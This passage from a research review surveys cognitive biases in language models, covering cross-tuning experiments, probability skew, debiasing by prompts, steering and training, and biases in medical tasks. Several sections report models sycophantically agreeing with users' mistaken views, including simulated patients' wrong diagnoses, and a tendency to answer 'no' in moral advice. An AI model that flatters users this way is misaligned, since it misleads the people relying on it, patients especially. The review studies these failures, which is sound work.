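Three of the same researchers later designed an experiment to separate the effects of the two stages (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*). They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose tuned versions had shown opposite biases on some tests. OLMo-7B is an earlier model in the Allen Institute's Olmo series, and its developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. Google had tuned T5-11B on Flan, a collection of single instructions and answers that covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

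The researchers tuned each base model separately on its own instruction data and on the other model's, a method they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine details such as the order of the training examples. This produced 12 models, which they tested for 32 biases, including all 30 from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

The random seed had a surprisingly large effect on bias scores. Three OLMo models tuned on the same Tulu data scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, so a developer who trained only one of them could have drawn the opposite conclusion from a developer who trained another. Averaging over three seeds made the scores more stable, but the averages still correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with the scores of the original tuned models.

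To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, called its bias vector, so that models with similar biases lie close together. The models should group by instruction dataset (Tulu or Flan) if instruction data determines the pattern, and by pretrained model (OLMo or T5) if pretraining does.

One measure of how well a grouping fits is the silhouette score. For each model, take the average distance a to the other members of its own group and the average distance b to the members of the other group. Its score is

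s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the grouping's score is the average over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and is around 0 when they overlap.

Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028, compared with 0.014 for random groups. Only the base-model result was statistically significant. An algorithm that divided the models into two groups without any information about their training also had a median score of 0.104 over 30 runs. When it used a separate score for each scenario instead of one score per bias, its groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

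Pretraining therefore matters more than the choice of instruction data in this experiment, but 0.104 is a low score, and models with the same pretraining still had quite different biases. The average distance was 1.18 between models that shared a base model and 1.33 between models that didn't, a difference of only 12%.

The averages for single biases show how uneven the effect is:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu data | OLMo, Flan data | T5, Tulu data | T5, Flan data |
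|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Hindsight | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Optimism | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Framing, hindsight and belief bias depended on the base model and hardly changed with the instruction data. Loss aversion depended on the instruction data rather than the base model, appearing after tuning on Tulu but not after tuning on Flan. I would not conclude much from that one result, though.

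 The original OLMo, which its developers tuned fully on Tulu, scored −0.02 for loss aversion.

The experiment probably overstates the role of pretraining, because its tuning was light. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models achieved at least 85% of the original fully tuned versions' improvement on MMLU but often had different biases. T5 scored 0.11 for framing after light tuning on Flan, while Google's fully tuned version scored 0.44. The fully tuned OLMo scored 0.35, so the wide gap between the base models in the first row of the table nearly disappears in the fully tuned versions.

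A second test partly answers this objection. Other groups had already fully tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of users' chatbot conversations. Grouping six of these models by base model again fitted better than grouping them by instruction data, with a silhouette score of 0.096 versus 0.014.

### What pretraining could contribute

"Pretraining" here covers a model's training text, its size and the design of its network. T5 and OLMo differ in all three, and any of them could explain why their biases differ. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are about the same size and have broadly similar designs, so their training text is a more likely explanation for the difference in their biases. But nobody in these studies trained the same network on two different bodies of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

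The training text is a plausible source of the biases. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training data. How often something appears in text can also differ from how often it happens, because people write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that base models overestimated rare actions at the expense of common ones, which Itzhak and colleagues cite as a sign of this reporting bias. A model that learned its text perfectly could therefore still misjudge how common something is.

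*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* gives preliminary evidence that relative value bias can also appear without instruction tuning or human feedback. A learner with this bias prefers options that did better than the alternatives they were paired with. Suppose option A paid $5 while its alternative paid $3, and option B paid $6 while its alternative paid $8. B is the better choice when A and B are offered together, but a learner with this bias tends to prefer A because it did better in its original pair.

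There is less evidence about the role of network design. A network's design must limit what it can compute, and the training objective can favour some answers, as with the preference for probable text that McCoy and colleagues found in o1. But a bias in a base model could come from the training text, the objective or the network, and researchers cannot tell which by comparing finished base models.

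### Probabilities that do not add up

The strongest evidence for post-training comes from a study of probability estimates. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%. The study's measure of bias, called skew, is the departure from that total:

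skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models they tested, 14 were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic.

These labels are misleading, because swapping the two probabilities leaves the skew unchanged. A model that gives success 90% and failure 10% scores zero, however unjustified its confidence is. In an example from the study, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic, although it rates success as far more likely than failure. Claude Haiku 4.5's skew was +6.1, which counts as optimistic, although its average estimates were about 50% for success and 56% for failure.

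Skew measures a real inconsistency. A positive score means the model overestimates the probability of whichever outcome the question names, as it might if its reasoning focused mainly on why that outcome could happen. A negative score means it underestimates that probability. Neither is rational, whatever the true probabilities are.

The inconsistency disappeared when a scenario stated the base rate, such as a 25% admission rate. The models then gave the stated figure and its complement, so they could follow the rule when they had a number to work from. The inconsistency also depended little on language. Across six languages, the standard deviation of the scores was 7.2 points between models but 1.5 points between languages for the same model. If the bias came from the tone of writing in a particular language, it should have varied more between languages.

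To isolate post-training, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chat versions:

| Model | Skew before post-training | Skew after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
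| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

Post-training did not reliably make the models more consistent. Their skew moved closer to zero in five models and further from zero in six. It fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. For example, Qwen3-14B's probabilities added up to 116% before post-training and almost exactly 100% after, while Llama-3.1-8B's total rose from about 102% to 122%.

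Some of the figures for the base models are unreliable, because the two larger Llama base models gave a readable answer only about 60% of the time and the Mistral base model only 11% of the time. Models within a family also share much of their training, so five Qwen models shifting in the same direction are not five independent results.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families differ because Qwen's training rewarded truthfulness more heavily, while Llama's gave more weight to helpfulness, which earlier studies have linked to overconfident answers. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test the reward models.

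A warning did not remove the bias in GPT-5.4, the only model the researchers tried one on. They told it that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they describe as removing about a third of its skew of +10.0. That comparison is doubtful because an average estimate and a skew are different quantities. If both estimates in every pair fell by 3.5 points, the skew would fall by 7.

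The study also checked two other rules of probability in five models. Conjunction errors were rare, occurring in 0% to 10% of cases in English. The models did much worse when the evidence grew gradually stronger. For example, the estimated chance that a student passes should rise as the student prepares more. Between 28% and 33% of the English comparisons went the wrong way, and Gemini Flash 3 reached 47% in Japanese. Random variation could account for some of these reversals, especially where two pieces of evidence differ only slightly.

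Cho and Koshiyama infer that post-training corrects one-step errors more easily than errors in a sequence of judgements. That is plausible, since the conjunction rule is famous and simple to state. But they did not give these tests to any base models, so they cannot show that post-training changed either kind of error.

### What human approval can teach

Preference training can create a bias even if raters have only a slight leaning. In the standard method, a reward model gives each answer a score r, chosen so that

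P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that disagrees 55% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. Training pushes the model towards higher reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum,

odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B) / β).

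With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to agree with a user's mistaken opinion 20% of the time would now agree 65% of the time. Real training does not reach this optimum exactly, but the calculation shows how a barely noticeable bias in the raters can become a strong bias in the model.

The habit in this example is sycophancy, which Cho and Koshiyama list among the documented side effects of training on human feedback. It can do harm in medicine. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* describes simulated consultations in which the patient suggests a wrong diagnosis. When the six models made a mistake, it matched the patient's suggestion between 47% and 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by only 7 to 9 points for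 GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The models gave the patient's opinion too much weight, since their accuracy fell. Some weight is reasonable, because a patient's opinion can be useful evidence. The study did not compare base models with tuned ones, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from human feedback.

In four studies of moral advice, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They found two biases in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. One was omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, which was stronger in the models than in people. The other was a tendency to answer "no". For example, a model might say no when asked whether to report a colleague, and also say no when asked whether to keep quiet.

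404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that when the researchers turned everyday dilemmas from Reddit around in this way, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

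The fourth study looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. A base model might appear unbiased only because it does not engage with the question, but Centaur's training had prepared it for questions of this kind. This suggests that the biases come from chatbot training rather than from tuning in general.

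Formatting could still affect such comparisons. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. The biases that Cheung and colleagues found appeared across different prompting methods, so formatting is a less likely explanation for them.

Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate answers is not enough to detect these biases. A rater who sees only one of the two questions about the colleague may find "no" sensible and cautious. The contradiction appears only when somebody compares the two answers, which ordinary preference training does not require.

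A small pilot in *OptimismBench* found something similar in newer models. When Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, six gave ratings that added up to less than 100. Llama 3.3 70B's ratings added up to about 30, so it advised against both. When asked for probabilities, the same model overestimated both outcomes. A model can lean towards "yes" on one type of question and "no" on another, and correcting one bias could make the other worse.

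### Do the two studies conflict?

*Planted in Pretraining* (Itzhak and colleagues) attributes biases mainly to pretraining, while *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama) concludes that post-training sets their direction, but the two papers measured different things. The first compared patterns across 32 biases, and its test of optimism bias gave scores near zero for every combination tested. The second followed a single inconsistency that was not among the 32.

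Itzhak and colleagues also trained their models less, using only instruction tuning, most of it light, whereas the chat models in *OptimismBench* had gone through their developers' full post-training. This may matter because, according to the formula for preference training, the training multiplies the odds the model started with. Suppose two base models give a biased answer 20% and 60% of the time. If light tuning doubles the odds, the rates become 33% and 75%, and the models still differ in which answer they usually give. If heavier training multiplies the odds by ten, the rates become 71% and 94%, and both models usually give the biased answer. The same process could therefore make pretraining look decisive after light tuning and post-training look decisive after heavier training.

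The Llama models fit this account. Their skews ranged from −33.7 to +1.9 before post-training and from +7.3 to +21.9 afterwards, so they ended up closer together and all positive. The Qwen models fit it less well, because post-training lowered all their skews but left them about as far apart as before.

*OptimismBench* cannot show that the post-training recipe alone determines the direction, because the model families also differ in pretraining. Llama's base models might respond to any post-training by shifting upward. Researchers could settle this by cross-tuning, giving a Llama base model Qwen's full post-training and a Qwen base model Llama's. If the direction followed the recipe, developers could change the bias from one release to the next without changing the model's capability. If it followed the base model, the bias would be harder to remove, because every new version built on that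 model would start with the same tendency.

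## Attempts to remove biases

If training can introduce a bias or reverse its direction, developers should in principle be able to remove one through training. Researchers have also tried methods that take less computation, such as adding a warning to the prompt or altering the network's internal activity while it runs. Most of these methods reduce some bias on the test they were designed for, but there is much less evidence that the improvement carries over to other tasks.

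### Warnings and other changes to the prompt

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: A Survey and Mitigation Experiments*, borrowed two instructions from crowdsourcing, where many people label data online. One instruction is to watch for a named bias, and the other is to give the answer that most people would give. The researchers tried each instruction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the models judged which of two answers to a question was better.

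In the test for the bandwagon effect, the model was told that most people preferred one answer, then asked again with the majority said to prefer the other. The table shows how often the model chose the majority's answer both times. A model answering at random would do so 25% of the time.

| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| Give reasons | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| Beware of the bandwagon effect | 26.0% | 14.2% |
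| Answer as most people would | 95.5% | 25.5% |

The bias tested was following the majority. A warning halved it in GPT-3.5 and cut it by a third in GPT-4. Asking for the popular answer predictably made the bias worse.

Warning GPT-4 about order bias did not help. With the warning, the model chose whichever answer was listed first in both orders 4.3% of the time, down from 6.2%, but it chose whichever was listed second 11.0% of the time, up from 9.0%, so the total barely changed. The method also requires somebody to know in advance which bias to name.

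Later results are no more encouraging. A warning removed only part of GPT-5.4's inconsistency in *OptimismBench*, and Kraishan's instruction to restate every number barely weakened anchoring. *CogBias* tested a general instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. On questions from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, average accuracy across the three models fell by 4.4 percentage points. It rose from 18% to 24% for framing but fell from 43% to 22% for hyperbolic discounting. Accuracy here means matching the answer to the control version, so an instruction that made a model more cautious about everything could lower its score without making it more biased.

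The same study found a large benefit for opinion surveys, where the models tended to pick the first option. Their score for ignoring position rose by 40.5 points. However, the researchers also shuffled the options when they added the instruction. A model that expects living standards to improve would pick "get better" whether it came first or third, so shuffling alone can make the model seem less biased toward the first position.

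Removing the misleading text would make a warning unnecessary, and Sumita and colleagues mention a method that has the model rewrite its own prompt. This could work for an irrelevant anchor, since the question is complete without it. Framing is harder to remove because the outcomes have to be worded somehow. The model also has to recognise which details are irrelevant, which it may be unable to do.

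Psychologists also ask people to consider the opposite, by listing reasons why their first answer might be wrong. This suits errors that come from looking at only one side of a question. A model that overestimates the chances of both success and failure might do better if it had to argue for each before estimating either. I expect the technique to help less with bias from option order, which comes from the position of the answers rather than their content.

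### Steering the network's internal activity

Steering changes the numbers inside a network as it processes a prompt, without changing the prompt itself. At each layer, the network represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If prompts that encourage a bias consistently produce activations in a different part of that space from prompts that discourage it, researchers can calculate the direction from one group to the other and shift activations away from the biased group to try to reduce the bias.

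*CogBias* applies this to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for four families of bias: judgement (anchoring, for example), information processing (choosing between two texts by their order), social stereotypes, and response habits such as picking the first option in a survey. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that contain the same question. One adds that a certain mental shortcut usually gives good answers, and the other adds that the shortcut can lead to errors.
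2. Record the activation h at the last token of each prompt.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction: v = mean(h, shortcut encouraged) − mean(h, shortcut discouraged).
4. While the model answers a new question, subtract a multiple of v at a chosen layer: h′ = h − αv.

The researchers scaled v to a length of 1, so α is the distance by which they moved each activation.

A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the network's activations with 97.8% accuracy. The researchers take this as evidence that the network encodes the biases, but it may show only that the network encodes the difference between two instructions. They had rejected an earlier design for that reason, because its classifier was almost perfect even at the first layer, where the network has hardly begun to process meaning. In the new design, accuracy for judgement biases still averaged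 99.8% over all 80 layers, so it was almost certainly high at the early layers too.

At the best settings, steering reduced the bias score by 26% to 32%, but random directions did about as well. At a strength of α = 1.5, the learned direction for judgement biases lowered Llama's score by 0.121, while random directions lowered it by 0.111 on average. In Qwen, the figures were 0.120 and 0.123. None of the eight comparisons, one for each bias family in each model, showed a statistically significant difference.

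The improvement therefore probably came from disturbing the network, regardless of the direction of the disturbance. A disturbed model may give fewer biased answers because it gives fewer sensible answers of any kind. In a preliminary test, very strong steering eliminated biased answers, but a strength of only 0.5 had already reduced accuracy on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, from 100% to 6.7%.

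The study's headline figures make the side effects easy to underestimate. They pair a 26% to 32% reduction in bias with negligible harm to Llama on 25 standard tests, but those tests used a steering strength of 0.1, which reduced Llama's bias by only 5% to 9%. The larger reductions needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. With judgement steering at 2.2, Qwen's scores on the tests fell by 19 points on average, and by about 50 points on medical exam questions.

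A direction learned from one family of bias worked almost as well on the others, but random directions also worked, so this is weak evidence of transfer. Directions did not transfer between the two models, and those for the same family were almost perpendicular.

### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

Training has worked better, at least for questions with a correct answer. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule.

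In one task, an assistant recommends flights to a user over five rounds. Each round offers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user picks the best one according to fixed preferences that the assistant cannot see. The program gives every possible set of preferences a probability and updates it after each choice:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this choice under these preferences.

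According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often default to simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. But a user who chooses a $500 direct flight over a $200 flight with two stops is less likely to give price much weight.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a version on the users' true choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues compared the two versions in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). On new flights, Google's Gemma 2 9B agreed with the program 84% of the time after training on the program's recommendations and 69% after training on the true choices. The untrained model did little better than the 33% expected by chance.

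This comparison favours the model that learned from the program, since the program is also the standard for judging the models. But the program's recommendations could plausibly be better training examples than the user's true choices. In the early rounds, nobody can know what the user wants, so predicting the true choice is partly luck. The program recommends the best guess from the evidence so far, so each example shows how much to conclude from that evidence.

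The model's mistakes suggest that it learned more than a list of good recommendations. When it missed the program's top choice, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the last. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the user's preferences more accurately from its activations than from those of the model trained on true choices. Inserting these estimates into that model brought its recommendations closer to the program's but did not make them match.

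Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can generalise such skills to new domains. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) says the gains came from recommendation and shopping tasks, and cautions that imitating the program is evidence only about the behaviour tested. Choosing flights and shopping both involve inferring someone's stable tastes from a few choices, so success at both does not show that a model would use the 1% base rate in the cancer problem or avoid the conjunction fallacy.

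A model can also calculate a Bayesian update instead of learning to approximate it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry and colleagues, 2026) finds that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs within a prompt, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. But code helps only after the model has turned the situation into numbers, and a bias can enter at that step.

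### Correcting for raters' biases

Preference training has no program to supply the right answer. It relies on raters' verdicts, and even a slight leaning among raters can become a strong one in the model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose giving less weight to verdicts that look biased. They add a factor w to the usual formula for the reward model:

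P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(r_A − r_B))).

The standard method uses the same w for every comparison. Horter and colleagues ask another language model how likely it is that bias influenced the rater's choice. If that probability is D, then

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

Suppose three raters commit the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem and one does not. With equal weights, the reward model learns the fallacy because the mistaken verdicts outnumber the correct one. Now suppose k = 10, θ = 0.5, and the judging model gives D = 0.8 for the mistaken verdicts and 0.2 for the correct one. The correct verdict gets a weight of 0.95, and the three mistaken ones get about 0.05 each, or 0.14 together. At the start of training, when the two answers have equal scores, the correct verdict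 therefore has almost seven times as much effect on the reward model as the other three combined.

Horter and colleagues turned Malberg and colleagues' questions, apart from those on stereotyping, into pairs of biased and unbiased answers. They labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, without using human raters. Mistral 7B chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after ordinary preference training and 67.6% after training with the correction. When half the labels favoured the biased answer, it chose the unbiased answer 47.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.7% with the correction. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by half a point, which could be due to chance.

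The benefit depended on whether the judging model could recognise the bias. For 21 kinds of bias, it identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and the correction raised the rate of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For four kinds that it could barely recognise, the gain was at most one point. The method still required someone to know which answers were unbiased, because the researchers used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find where the judge was consistently wrong and reverse its verdicts.

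Horter and colleagues tested transfer for anchoring only. They trained a model on 205 questions about eight biases, then gave it 100 anchoring questions from a separate set by Malberg and colleagues. It chose the unbiased answer 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% without the training. Picking one of the two answers at random would score 50%, so the training made the model choose the biased answer less often but did not teach it to solve the new questions.

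### A model trained for calibrated decisions

Developers can avoid raters by scoring a model's probabilities against what happens. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, returns choices and probabilities instead of text. Its developer trained the probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the predictions given a 70% chance should come true.

Jev still shows several biases. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) collected 41,500 responses from Jev in September and October 2026 for *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*. Jev answered all nine puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem correctly every time, but its results on other tasks were mixed.

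In the anchoring test, Jev recommended a prison sentence in a shoplifting case after reading that somebody had rolled two dice. Its average sentence was 6.25 months when the dice added up to 3 and 6.55 months when they added up to 9. In the experiment that inspired this test, the same two numbers moved people's sentences from 5.28 to 7.81 months, a difference about eight times as large. Jev's effect is small, but it is hard to explain as a reasonable inference from the number, because a dice roll is obviously irrelevant to the crime.

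On other biases, Jev's choices and probabilities often gave different impressions:

| Test | Choices | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, classic version | Safe option in 100% of answers about gains and 97% about losses | Describing losses raised the gamble's probability by 34 points |
| Framing, adapted version | Safe option every time | Describing losses lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points |
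| Conjunction, classic version | Correct every time | 87% to 94% for the correct answer |
| Conjunction, adapted version | Wrong every time | 2% to 3% for the correct answer |
| Sunk cost, both versions | Refused to invest every time | Past spending raised the probability of investing by 5 to 9 points |

Jev's choices were far less sensitive to framing than people's are, but its probabilities shifted a good deal. They moved in the human direction in one version and in the opposite direction in the other, so testing only one version would have given a misleading picture of the bias. The shifts could matter in practice because software may act on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues describe a customer-service system that handles a request automatically only if the probability is at least 80%. If the probability fell from 83% to 77%, the system would send the customer to a human, even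 though Jev's preferred option had not changed.

The conjunction results are the most worrying. The researchers wrote 30 more scenarios after seeing the contrast between the two versions. Jev violated the conjunction rule in 54% of its responses to these scenarios. It was right every time in eleven scenarios and wrong every time in nine. In two others, reversing the order of the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Its perfect score on the classic version may therefore reflect familiarity with the Linda problem, though the study does not prove this.

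A well-calibrated model can still make errors like these because calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A model that answers 1,000 questions with 95% confidence and gets 950 right is perfectly calibrated at that level, even if all 50 mistakes are conjunction fallacies. On the adapted question, Jev's confidence in its wrong answer was about 95%. The study did not include a version of Jev without calibration training, so it can't show whether that training made the biases smaller or larger.

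### Judgements without an agreed score

All these forms of training need a source of right answers. A program can calculate the best flight recommendation, and trainers can check a forecast against the outcome. But no calculation or outcome shows whether a manager should have spent 40% or 60% of a budget on promotion, since spending 40% may have been sensible even if the promotion failed.

Horter and colleagues trained models on questions like this, treating the option that scored as least biased on Malberg and colleagues' measure as the correct answer. A low score on that measure shows only that the answers are consistent, so a poor answer can be treated as correct.

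A developer could instead reward a model for making the same choice under two equivalent descriptions. But Jev chose the safe option every time in the adapted framing task, so this reward would not have corrected the 11-point shift in its probabilities. Rewarding consistent probabilities would discourage that shift, but it would also reward a model that always gave the safe option the same high probability, however good the gamble was.

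Somebody also has to decide which descriptions are equivalent. Saeedi and colleagues' two descriptions of an experimental medicine were not equivalent, so a model rewarded for treating them alike would learn to ignore a real difference.

### Overcorrection

Correcting a bias can also push a model past the right answer, though there is little direct evidence of this. In Sumita and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 slightly preferred longer answers (+0.031), but after a warning about verbosity bias it preferred shorter ones by an even smaller margin (−0.011). After a warning about order bias, it also shifted slightly towards the second-listed answer. Newer models' tendency to abandon projects because of past spending would be a more serious case of overcorrection, but nobody has traced it to an attempt at debiasing.

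There is still good reason to expect overcorrection, because debiasing data tends to consist of questions designed to elicit a bias. In Horter and colleagues' pairs, one answer always shows the bias and the other is always right, so a model can score well by avoiding anything that resembles the textbook mistake. Suppose a model is asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist. Neither option includes the other, and her description makes "feminist" the better answer, but a model that had learned to distrust the description might choose "bank teller". Similarly, a model trained to ignore every number mentioned before an estimate would do well when the number was random but badly when it came from an expert.

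Models in *CogBias* became less accurate on hyperbolic discounting when told to think carefully, but accuracy alone does not show whether they became too impatient or too patient. A signed score would show the direction of the error. Developers could also include training questions on which the tempting answer is correct, so that a model that automatically rejected it would lose reward.

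## Biases in practical tasks

Researchers usually test for bias with a short story and a single question. The work people give to models is often longer, such as taking a patient's history, grading other systems' answers or managing a budget over many decisions. A bias found in a short test could grow in such work or disappear among other errors. Studies of these practical tasks nearly always simulate them with exam questions, invented patients or play money. Forecasting is the main exception, because forecasts are scored against real events.

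### Medical cases with misleading details

Much of the medical evidence comes from exam questions with a misleading detail added, as in the BiasMedQA benchmark. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, which describes the benchmark, reports that GPT-4 was notably more resistant to bias than the other five models tested.

The Radiological Society of North America's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a similar test in radiology by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto. They gave ten models 400 questions in the style of a specialist exam, half of them with images, and added one of three cues.

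| Cue | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |
| A hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The models scored lower than that on the image questions, so the cues led them to wrong answers and didn't just confuse them. Asking the models to look for misleading cues, or showing them an example of one, recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

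These figures probably overstate the harm in a hospital, where a radiologist's confident opinion is usually right. A model that is right 60% of the time on its own would do better by deferring to a colleague who is right 90% of the time. The test penalises all deference because its cues are designed to mislead, so it can't show whether a model defers too much to people who are usually right.

General warnings about bias do even less than warnings about a specific cue. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) gave an OpenAI model ten clinical cases, with and without a request to keep cognitive biases in mind. The request made the answers 50% longer and increased mentions of cognitive bias more than a hundredfold, but bias fell by only 6.9%, and none of the ten biases disappeared. This was a follow-up to their 2024 study, in which GPT-4 and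 Gemini 1.0 Pro answered vignettes as synthetic clinicians, so role-play may explain some of the bias found in the earlier study.

Glover's *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans* reports that the model named the correct bias in only 5% of responses and discussed anchoring in 16%, though anchoring was irrelevant to all ten cases. A doctor might trust these answers more because they discuss bias at length, even though the recommendations had hardly changed.

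A consultation gives a misleading idea more chances to influence a model. In the simulated consultations of *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, GPT-4o-mini played a patient who held to a wrong diagnosis through three rounds of conversation. Prompting the doctor model to watch for the patient's bias produced small, inconsistent gains. The researchers then had one model interview the patient and passed the transcript to o1-mini, a small reasoning model, for the diagnosis.

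| Interviewer | Diagnosis by | Accuracy, ordinary patient | Accuracy, insistent patient | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | o1-mini | 78.5% | 63.7% | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | o1-mini | 85.2% | 72.8% | 12.4 |
| o1-mini | o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 |

The study reports that the arrangement recovered about 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy in most models. That overstates its protection against bias, because o1-mini is also better at diagnosing ordinary patients. A better measure is how much accuracy falls with an insistent patient. That fall remained large whenever another model did the interviewing, and it grew when the interviewer was GPT-4o. When o1-mini did both the interview and the diagnosis, accuracy fell by only 2 points. Much of the loss may therefore arise during the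 interview, when the model fails to ask certain questions or goes along with the patient's idea. Vignettes that supply all the facts at once would not detect this effect.

A model's early guess can also bias its later reasoning. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes simulated cases in which models order tests and revise their diagnoses. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly inferred from a patient's medicines that the patient's immune system was weak, but assumed that HIV was the cause. It then pursued a cancer associated with HIV and missed the more likely diagnosis, a relapse of lymphoma. The evaluator called this anchoring, in the medical sense of holding on to an early impression. A few excerpts can't show how often this happens, and a wrong first guess may reflect a gap in knowledge instead.

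### Models that judge other models

Developers use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, both to rank systems and to supply rewards in training. This is a practical use, but researchers measure the judges' biases on benchmark data. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, with reasoning switched off in the models that have it.

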